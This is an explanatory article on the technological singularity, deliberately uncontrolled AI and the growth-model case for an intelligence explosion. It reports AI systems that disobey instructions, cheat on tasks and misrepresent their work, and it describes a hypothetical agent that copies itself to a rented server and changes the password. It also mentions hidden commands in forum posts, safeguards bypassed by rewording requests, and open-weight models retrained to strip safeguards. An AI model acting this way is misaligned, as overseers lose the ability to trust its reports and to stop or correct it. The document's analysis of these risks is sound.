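# The technological singularity and deliberately uncontrolled AI as extreme risks

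## The two scenarios and the basic ideas behind them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for humans to predict or control. Deliberately uncontrolled AI is an AI system whose maker or operator chose to give it harmful aims, leave out safeguards, or give up the means of stopping it. Both are among the more alarming ideas in public discussion of AI, and people often conflate them.

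They did so in the last days of January 2026. On 28 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion forum on which AI programs post and people may only read. Within days an account named "Evil" had posted a call for human extinction, as The Express Tribune reported in *Moltbook*. That Saturday Elon Musk, who has an AI company of his own, described the forum as "the very early stages of the singularity", a remark that Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, set beside a wider fear of bots taking over. (People had a large hand in all this: Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found no viral theme on the forum that began with a clearly autonomous program.)

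The reaction combined two fears. Musk's remark was about where the technology as a whole is heading, regardless of who builds it or what they intend. The call for extinction raised a worry about people. A person sets up each account, and someone who gives a harmless bot a murderous script might one day give the same script to a capable one.

In the singularity scenario, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it goes fast enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. It could end in superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field, before anyone has worked out how to check or correct what such a system does. Nobody in this story has to want a disaster. (The word "singularity" has other meanings too,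 some of them quite cheerful.)

In the other scenario, deliberate release, a person or group builds an AI system with a harmful aim, or removes the safeguards from an existing one, and sets it running in the world. They want the danger, or at least accept it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, lists malicious intent and the belief that people should have less control over AI among the possible motives, and notes great uncertainty about how common such motives are. The scenario requires a system able to do serious damage and a person willing to give up control of it, but the system does not have to be able to improve itself.

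### From language model to agent

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The model contains a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights or parameters. To train the network, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through it, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, after which the network can continue almost any passage plausibly.

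Further training then shapes that raw ability. People rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often replace the human raters by checking whether a solution works. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power but helps with hard problems.

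The everyday AI product is a chatbot. When someone asks for a plan for a three-day trip to Lisbon, the model writes an itinerary from what its training text contained about geography, transport and food. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) makes this point about the bots on Moltbook, which learned nothing new from what they read there.

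An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it plans and acts over many steps without a new instruction each time. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and software passes it to the model with a list of available tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. The model's output names an action, for example a search for flights. The software carries out the search and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The model then produces another action, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or some limit stops it. The same model can serve as a chatbot that writes an itinerary or as an agent that books the trip, depending on whether it is given the loop, tools and permissions to do so.

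OpenClaw, the open-source software behind many of the accounts on Moltbook, is a simple case. It can manage a calendar, write emails and shop online. Huamani (2026) explained in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that it runs on the owner's computer, with access to files and messaging apps, and that owners typically give each agent a few personality traits. According to Li, a timer starts the agent every four hours or more. The agent then reads the forum, may post, and goes idle until the next cycle, all without anyone prompting it.

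The weakness of this arrangement is that an agent can treat text it reads as an instruction. Kahn cites an analysis that found hidden commands in 2.6% of Moltbook posts. A chatbot that follows such a command produces a bad answer, but an agent that has its owner's passwords may send them to a stranger.

### Safeguards and open weights

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with or doing harm. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text and later train the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals. They also filter the finished model's inputs and outputs. For agents, they can add a sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent cannot post to the internet or alter important files, or require a person to approve risky steps. An everyday example is a chatbot that helps a student with chemistry homework but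 will not give instructions for making a nerve agent.

None of these layers is fully reliable. Users sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues report that models had become more robust to such attacks by 2025, but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least watch for abuse, close abusers' accounts, and repair the filter for all its users at once.

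That remedy is no longer available once the company publishes the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This openness also has considerable benefits. A hospital could train such a model further on medical notes and run it on its own machines, without sending patient data to anyone. Groups that could never pay the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model costs can build on an existing one, and outside researchers can look for its flaws.

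However, the same freedom lets a user train the safeguards away. The developer cannot see this happening, force users to accept a fix, or recall the copies. Developers can build in some protection earlier by removing harmful examples from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this was ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

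The gap between open and closed models matters a good deal for deliberate release. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If the gap stays that small, anything a few companies can do under supervision will fairly soon be possible for a great many people without supervision.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

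Misuse occurs when a person uses AI to cause harm while staying in control of it. For example, a swindler might have a chatbot write convincing fake emails from a bank. The chatbot follows the swindler's instructions and writes no more emails once the swindler stops asking for them.

Misalignment occurs when an AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend. An "aim" here means what the system's behaviour tends towards, and does not imply consciousness. A mild everyday case is a chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan. Its developers wanted helpful answers and used people's approval to measure helpfulness, but people also approve of flattery. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

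Misalignment can also arise when the feedback is accurate. In another experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its behaviour in training had fitted two aims equally well, collecting the coin and reaching that spot, so it was unclear which one it had learned until the coin was moved.

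Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Everyday life offers no full example, but suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server, changes the password, and keeps sending payments after its owner has switched off the laptop. The owner can still call the bank and the server company. Loss of control in the serious sense begins when such calls no longer help, or when they help only with enormous sacrifices.

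Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control over AI systems. The systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must tend to use those capabilities that way, and people must have deployed them where they have, or can get, the necessary access. The reviewers judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Agents have since become much better at keeping track of them.

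Misalignment, misuse and loss of control overlap, and the two scenarios involve them differently. In the singularity scenario, misalignment is usually the explanation for why a very capable system would act against people. Deliberate release begins as misuse, because a person wants the harm, and becomes loss of control once that person gives up the means of stopping the system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, but they give this route one paragraph and call misalignment the more common concern.

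Two further terms describe how bad the outcome could be. A catastrophic risk threatens harm on a vast scale, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions of people. An existential risk threatens human extinction or permanent disempowerment, a future in which people may survive but never again decide what happens to them. The pandemic would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. The two terms are easily confused, but an argument that AI could help to kill a great many people does not show that it could help to kill everyone. The experts whom Bengio and colleagues survey disagree about whether loss of control could lead to extinction. Some find it plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

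### Where AI stands in December 2026

Later arguments depend on how much AI can do unaided, especially how much AI research it can do. The most widely quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that AI models' longest time horizon for software tasks was about five hours at the start of 2026. The next model in the same series reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By Cotra's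 figures, it had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

These numbers need careful interpretation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background could do in two hours. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR also has few tasks at the longest durations, and for many of them it has only estimated how long a human would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure even as they grow.

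AI also writes most of the code at leading developers. Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that AI was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code by June. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI writes 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the research, since someone still has to choose what to build and judge whether it worked. In September, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, as Newsroom America noted in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot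 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Judgement remains the weak point of AI models. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to how developers train models. Automatic marking has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, but it works badly where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. How far progress on easily checked work carries over to work that is hard to check is still uncertain, and the singularity scenario depends heavily on the answer.

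Each scenario raises three questions: what it claims, how seriously researchers take it, and how it differs from other arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

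## Three meanings of "technological singularity"

People use "technological singularity" for three different claims, which Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The first is that technological change keeps speeding up. The second is that humans cannot foresee what will happen once minds smarter than theirs exist. The third is that machines able to design better machines will set off a runaway growth of intelligence. Yudkowsky complained that people mash these claims together into "Singularity paste". He observed that they support each other in their modest forms but tend to contradict each other in their strong ones. For example, anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 is claiming to foresee a world with superhuman minds, which a strict believer in the event horizon thinks impossible.

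### Origins of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for instance, grows without limit as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density seems to become infinite and the known laws of physics no longer apply.

The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word "singularity" to history in the 1950s. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a colleague's recollection that von Neumann saw ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge used the word for the creation of minds greater than human, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in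 the 1993 paper, which he wrote for a NASA symposium. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put it in the title of a 2005 book. The philosopher Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* that people now often use it to mean the intelligence explosion, an idea much older than Vinge's article.

### Accelerating change

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. He argues that progress grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that people miss this because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. In his example, lily pads that cover less than 1% of a lake need only seven more doublings to cover all of it.

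Kurzweil estimates that the rate of innovation doubles every ten years, so he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, with the first 100 of those taking only 25 calendar years. A smooth doubling every decade gives closer to 30. The growth is always finite, because an exponential curve has no point where it becomes infinite, as 1/x does at x = 0. Kurzweil accepts that the "rupture" is only how a very steep slope would look to people with unenhanced brains.

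Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s computers will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse in writing so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He puts the singularity in 2045. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) calls human-level machine intelligence "just the precursor" and says that the singularity comes later, when machines redesign themselves too quickly for ordinary humans to follow. This description also includes the intelligence explosion and the event horizon. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps both dates and describes the singularity as people merging with AI by connecting their brains to computers.

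Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. Kurzweil puts the computing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects industry to produce roughly that much new capacity every year by the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts found it unclear why the great disruption would come at the billionfold mark rather than in the early 2030s, and whether the software would be ready in time.

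The computing trend is the easiest part of the forecast to check. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technology, including how much of it a given sum buys, was doubling about every year. At that rate, computing power per dollar would have grown about 260,000-fold over eighteen years. In the sequel he puts the increase at 11,200-fold, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. That is still rapid exponential growth, but well below the rate he had given in 2005.

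Progress in general is harder to measure because it has no unit. Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily. To show that the pattern doesn't depend on his choice of events, he combines fifteen lists from different sources. However, all fifteen could share a bias, because people remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones. Theodore Modis, a physicist who analysed these lists, thinks that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks just like an exponential at first but eventually flattens.

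Accelerating change is the claim that the pace of innovation across many fields will keep rising for decades. It implies neither of the other two claims. More researchers and cheaper computers could speed up progress without producing a machine smarter than people, and a smooth trend would make the future easier to forecast.

### The event horizon

Vinge cared much more about superhuman intelligence driving change than about the speed of change. "The superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches. He saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Any of these could bring humanity to "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

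Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that was faster than humans by a similar margin would do things they could not anticipate. Vinge distinguished between a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is human-like but runs at very high speed, and a "strongly superhuman" mind, which differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran for a thousand years. The case for a horizon rests mostly on strong superhumanity, since people already know a good deal about how human-like minds behave.

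Yudkowsky illustrates the strict version of the claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as it does, but even a weak player can predict that it will win. People may likewise foresee some broad results of superhuman intelligence without foreseeing the steps. Vinge himself speculated at length about life after the singularity, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he claimed only that what lies beyond it is less predictable than what came before.

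The claim that there is a horizon can be tested only after superhuman minds appear. It would hold if informed forecasts of what followed did no better than guesses. Until then, people can look for signs of whether such minds are coming at all. Vinge wrote that if they were not, hardware gains would level off because engineers could not automate the design work, leaving the world with powerful machines that never reached superhuman intelligence.

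A horizon can occur without a long acceleration before it or runaway improvement after it. Vinge also expected runaway improvement, but a single superhuman machine could still be impossible for humans to predict even if it were too expensive to improve.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

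Good claimed that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition does not guarantee one. The machine he defines could design a better machine, but doing so might take a long time, and the next improvement might be harder. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, because an explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process keeps accelerating if AI systems get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from ones in which AI must also improve chip technology or chip production.

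An intelligence explosion would bring a burst of accelerating change, at least in AI, but it need not follow Kurzweil's smooth curve. It would also make much of the future hard to foresee. Good expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way", though people might still predict some of the results correctly.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil quoted the passage in 2005 but stopped just before this condition. Vinge included it but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

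The proviso concerns whether people can rely on the machine; the explosion could happen either way. People would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative from the start. Good had similarly written in a 1959 report, excerpted in Stafforini's collection of quotations, that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He was still ambivalent in 1965. His paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, but when he tries to put a monetary value on it, he remarks that "the sign is uncertain".

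### Human-level AI, superintelligence and economic growth

All three claims differ from the claim that human-level AI will arrive. Kurzweil calls human-level AI a precursor, while Vinge and Good both require greater-than-human intelligence. Good did expect the gap between human-level AI and ultraintelligence to be small. When the computer scientist B. V. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way, Good replied that doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent machine. That was a guess about engineering, and human-level AI could in principle exist for a long time before anything much more intelligent did.

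Superintelligence is a level of ability, and an intelligence explosion is one process that might produce it. Human researchers could instead build superintelligence gradually by ordinary methods, and an explosion could stop before reaching that level.

Economic growth is an increase in what people and machines produce. Cheap energy and capable robots could make an economy grow very fast without any superhuman intelligence. An intelligence explosion inside one company might run for months before it had much effect on national output.

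### Three hard cases

Suppose that a decade contains a century of progress, but people still direct the research and understand the results. This is an extreme form of accelerating change, with no event horizon. It is also an intelligence explosion if AI systems design their own successors, but not if human scientists do the work with excellent tools. Good's proviso holds in such an explosion because the AI systems remain under human direction. If the rate of progress has doubled every ten years since 2000, as Kurzweil estimates, the first decade to contain a century of progress begins in about 2028, some seventeen years before his singularity.

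A superintelligence might instead arrive slowly, after thirty years of mostly human research. In his 2005 talk, Vinge calls a transition that takes years a "soft takeoff", so gradual that people might argue about when it began, and one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours a "hard takeoff". He would count both as a singularity because both end with a superhuman mind. The thirty-year version would not be an intelligence explosion, which requires rapid feedback. It would give people time to study each system before building the next, but slowness alone would not make the final system controllable.

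In 2026, AI systems took only months to settle a series of famous open problems in mathematics. This progress was fast and surprising, but it was confined to some fields, so it is evidence of acceleration in those fields and only weak evidence about technology as a whole. It did not create an event horizon in Vinge's sense, since mathematicians can study the proofs and computers can check them. Nor was it an intelligence explosion, because proving a theorem does not normally help anyone build a better theorem-prover. It does support part of Good's argument, that machines can outdo the best people at very demanding intellectual work. AI research, where success is harder to check, is the more important test.

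### The old dates in late 2026

Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. He described the machine more accurately, as a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and handle language well. Current AI models closely fit this description.

Vinge said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so about four years of that range remain. The best models exceed almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they still fall short of Vinge's and Good's standards because their judgement is weak. Vinge would have expected hardware progress to stall in the early 2000s if the singularity were not going to happen, but it did not stall then.

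Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks far more plausible than it did in 2005, but his standard is demanding. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, he requires AI to match the top experts in every field, which no single human has done. He also points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, since instantly answering any mathematical problem would reveal that it was a machine. His 2045 date is harder to assess because it marks a chosen point on a curve, and it is not obvious what anyone would observe that year to confirm it.

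Loose use of the word further confuses these comparisons. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we are now in the singularity", but he also described the transition as part of one exponential with no decisive tipping point. His claim is closest to one about accelerating change. It could be true while people still direct AI research, and it does not establish that an intelligence explosion has begun.

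### Why the risk argument depends on the intelligence explosion

Accelerating change is a reason to worry that laws and institutions will fall behind, but it does not explain why people would lose control of the technology. The event horizon adds uncertainty, which is a reason for caution. But an inability to predict the future is, by itself, no more evidence for catastrophe than for a golden age.

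People could lose control during an intelligence explosion if a dangerous flaw passed from one generation of AI to the next before anyone found it. Good's proviso matters so much because people might have no chance to correct the system later, so they would need a controllable one before the process began. Researchers can already examine some premises of the intelligence explosion, above all whether AI's contribution to AI research can speed up that research enough to keep the process going.

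## The argument that AI research done by AI leads to an explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion rests on four premises. The first is that AI systems will be able to do most of the research that improves AI. The second is that more research effort makes progress faster. The third is that each advance makes the next one harder to find, but not so much harder that it cancels out the extra effort. The fourth is that limited computing power, slow experiments and limited energy do not hold the process back. If all four are true, progress accelerates even if no company hires another human researcher. If one is badly wrong, AI still helps with research, but the acceleration does not last.

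Most recent work concerns an explosion that comes from software alone, in which AI systems find better training methods, code and data while the company keeps the chips it has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this route because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of construction and manufacturing. The paper came out of a University of Cambridge programme in September 2026. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

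### The growth model

The standard model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates ideas. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a company's AI systems can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Let R be research effort. The growth rate of A, the proportion by which it rises in a given time, is then:

growth rate of A = k·R^λ·A^(−β)

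The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress only ten times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the pace unless effort rises to make up for it.

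While people do the research, R depends on how fast a company can hire. Once AI systems do it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If R grows in step with A, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k·A^(λ−β)

The outcome now depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. If it is, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

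Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so it divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. Ten doublings make a 1,024-fold gain:

| λ − β | r, if β = 1 | Tenth doubling takes | 1,024-fold gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |

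A modest change in the exponents determines whether a thousandfold gain takes three years or ten. Even the slowest case would be only a little slower than recent progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time for a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the industry achieved that gain while adding people and chips every year, whereas the modelled gain would come with no new chips and no people at all.

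When λ−β is 0.2, the first doubling takes 6 months, the second 5.2, the third 4.5, and so on, each about 13% shorter than the last. Although there are infinitely many doublings, their durations add up to only about 46 months. In the model, A therefore exceeds every finite number before the end of the fourth year. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like that of 1/x at zero.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He traces the infinity to an assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, a human or machine has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test that system and put it to work. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time. If it can never fall below a week, a year contains at most 52 cycles, and 52 finite gains cannot add up to infinity. For the curve to reach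 infinity, the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero.

In the worked example, the sixth doubling takes three months, about as long as a company now needs to train a leading model, and the thirty-ninth takes less than a day. Long before then, the process would meet other limits, since chips run at a finite speed and every algorithm needs some minimum number of steps to do a job. However, a limit on the generation time does not rule out growth faster than any exponential. Ord thinks a strong feedback loop would normally produce such growth without reaching infinity.

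Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. As A rises, the company gets more AI researchers, but not cleverer ones. Since the company could also use its AI to make the researchers cleverer, he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### How much AI research AI can do

Anthropic's figures show how fast AI has moved into research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at the company rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Over a much shorter period, from March to August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI, for its part, reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence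 Explosion?*

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate, but AI has made progress here too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. The 2025 models outperformed the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time. Another automated system produced its own research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

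AI systems still fail in ways that a research manager would find hard to tolerate. Chan and colleagues write that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 cannot solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that take experienced researchers hours or days.

Chan and colleagues estimate when AI could take over longer projects by extrapolating METR's time horizons, the measure of task length described earlier. These have doubled about every three months since 2024, and if that continues, AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. That date is plausible, because if models could do tasks that take a working week in November 2026 and the length doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, they will reach three-month tasks around the end of 2027. The weakness of this estimate is again that METR's tasks are self-contained,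 whereas the goal of a real research project changes along the way.

Even a small amount of work that AI can't automate could greatly limit how much faster progress becomes. Suppose that improving a model takes two equally long jobs, and AI learns to do one of them instantly. The process then takes half as long, and further improvement at that job can't shorten it any more. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the other job holds it back. Some jobs also have little room for improvement. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, optimizing it can at most double its speed.

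The usual reply is that automation need not be complete if it advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Davidson and colleagues, which found conditions under which automation in both software and hardware advances fast enough to overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, so this reply is still theoretical.

A large gain in coding output can lead to a much smaller gain in overall AI progress. At Anthropic, the code that each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company's technical staff estimated in a survey that AI raised their productivity about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR's November estimate of the speed-up in the company's overall AI progress is lower still, at about twofold, though the three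 figures cover different months and measure different things.

Believers in an explosion can answer that doubling the pace of a field is a large effect. They can add that the gains shrink because people still have to choose the projects and check the results, so the effect would grow once AI took over those jobs too. That is a good reply if people are the bottleneck, but replacing them would change much less if the work is mostly waiting for experiments to finish.

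### What more research effort buys

If AI could match expert researchers, a company would have an enormous number of them. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

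It is much less clear how far such a workforce would speed up progress. Chan and colleagues observe that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers. This suggests that effort matters, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding far more researchers. Suppose a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, a 10,000-fold increase. Progress would immediately become 100 times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only about six times as fast if λ is 0.2.

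λ may be low at that scale. Many problems have to be solved in order, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and millions of researchers would often pursue the same idea. A large number of mediocre researchers might also fail to do what one brilliant researcher could. Economists have tested their growth models on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has seen a field increase its workforce 10,000-fold.

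Speed may partly make up for this. Besides outnumbering human researchers, AI researchers can work faster and without breaks, and greater speed helps even when tasks must be done in sequence. Greater ability could help more still, if one excellent idea is worth more than a thousand ordinary ones. The equation combines number, speed and quality in the single quantity R, and no one yet knows how to convert between them.

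### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, mainly by challenging its assumptions about growth. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear improvement at particular tasks, such as chess. He concludes that defenders of sustained explosive growth have not given enough evidence for such a strong claim.

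The history of research supports him on the first point. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. This alone does not settle whether progress will accelerate, because the growth model already includes diminishing returns. β is positive in all three rows of the table, and progress still accelerates in one of them. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and in the fields economists have studied, it could grow only as fast as institutions trained and hired people. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They calculate that with full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would expand an AI workforce by that much in months or years.

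Determining which effect is stronger requires an estimate of r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three subfields of AI. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But two of the three 90% intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade. The third is 1.07 to 3.21.

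Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would imply. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This calculation leaves out every other bottleneck. It also implies that progress would become infinitely fast within about two more months, so the model must become unreliable soon after progress reaches ten times today's pace, if not before.

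The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, whereas Jones's model normally assumes they make less than twice as much. This is possibly because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and some of its effect was counted as the effect of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

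The measure of effort is also rough. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in a subfield, which leaves out useful work by people in neighbouring ones. This could make the estimate too high or too low. Most estimates probably also put r too low because they cover only the first stage of training, and leave out later training and the tools that let a model act as an agent. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and models in this debate as flawed and want AI companies to run experiments instead. Their results make an explosion a serious possibility but are far too uncertain to show that one would follow full automation.

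Current data support Thorstad's observation about linear gains. The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single index of AI capability, and Cunningham and colleagues find that each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points to it. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces only linear growth in the score. But whether an explosion follows depends on how much additional research each point brings. If every point raised research output by a fixed percentage, a steadily rising score would mean exponentially rising output.

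### Computing power, experiments and energy

Researchers can test most ideas in AI only by training a model and seeing whether it improves, which requires chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about nine-tenths of its computing power for research and development on experiments and other training runs that did not directly produce a released model. A company that suddenly had 20 million automated researchers would have no more chips than before, and it would need many of those chips to run the researchers.

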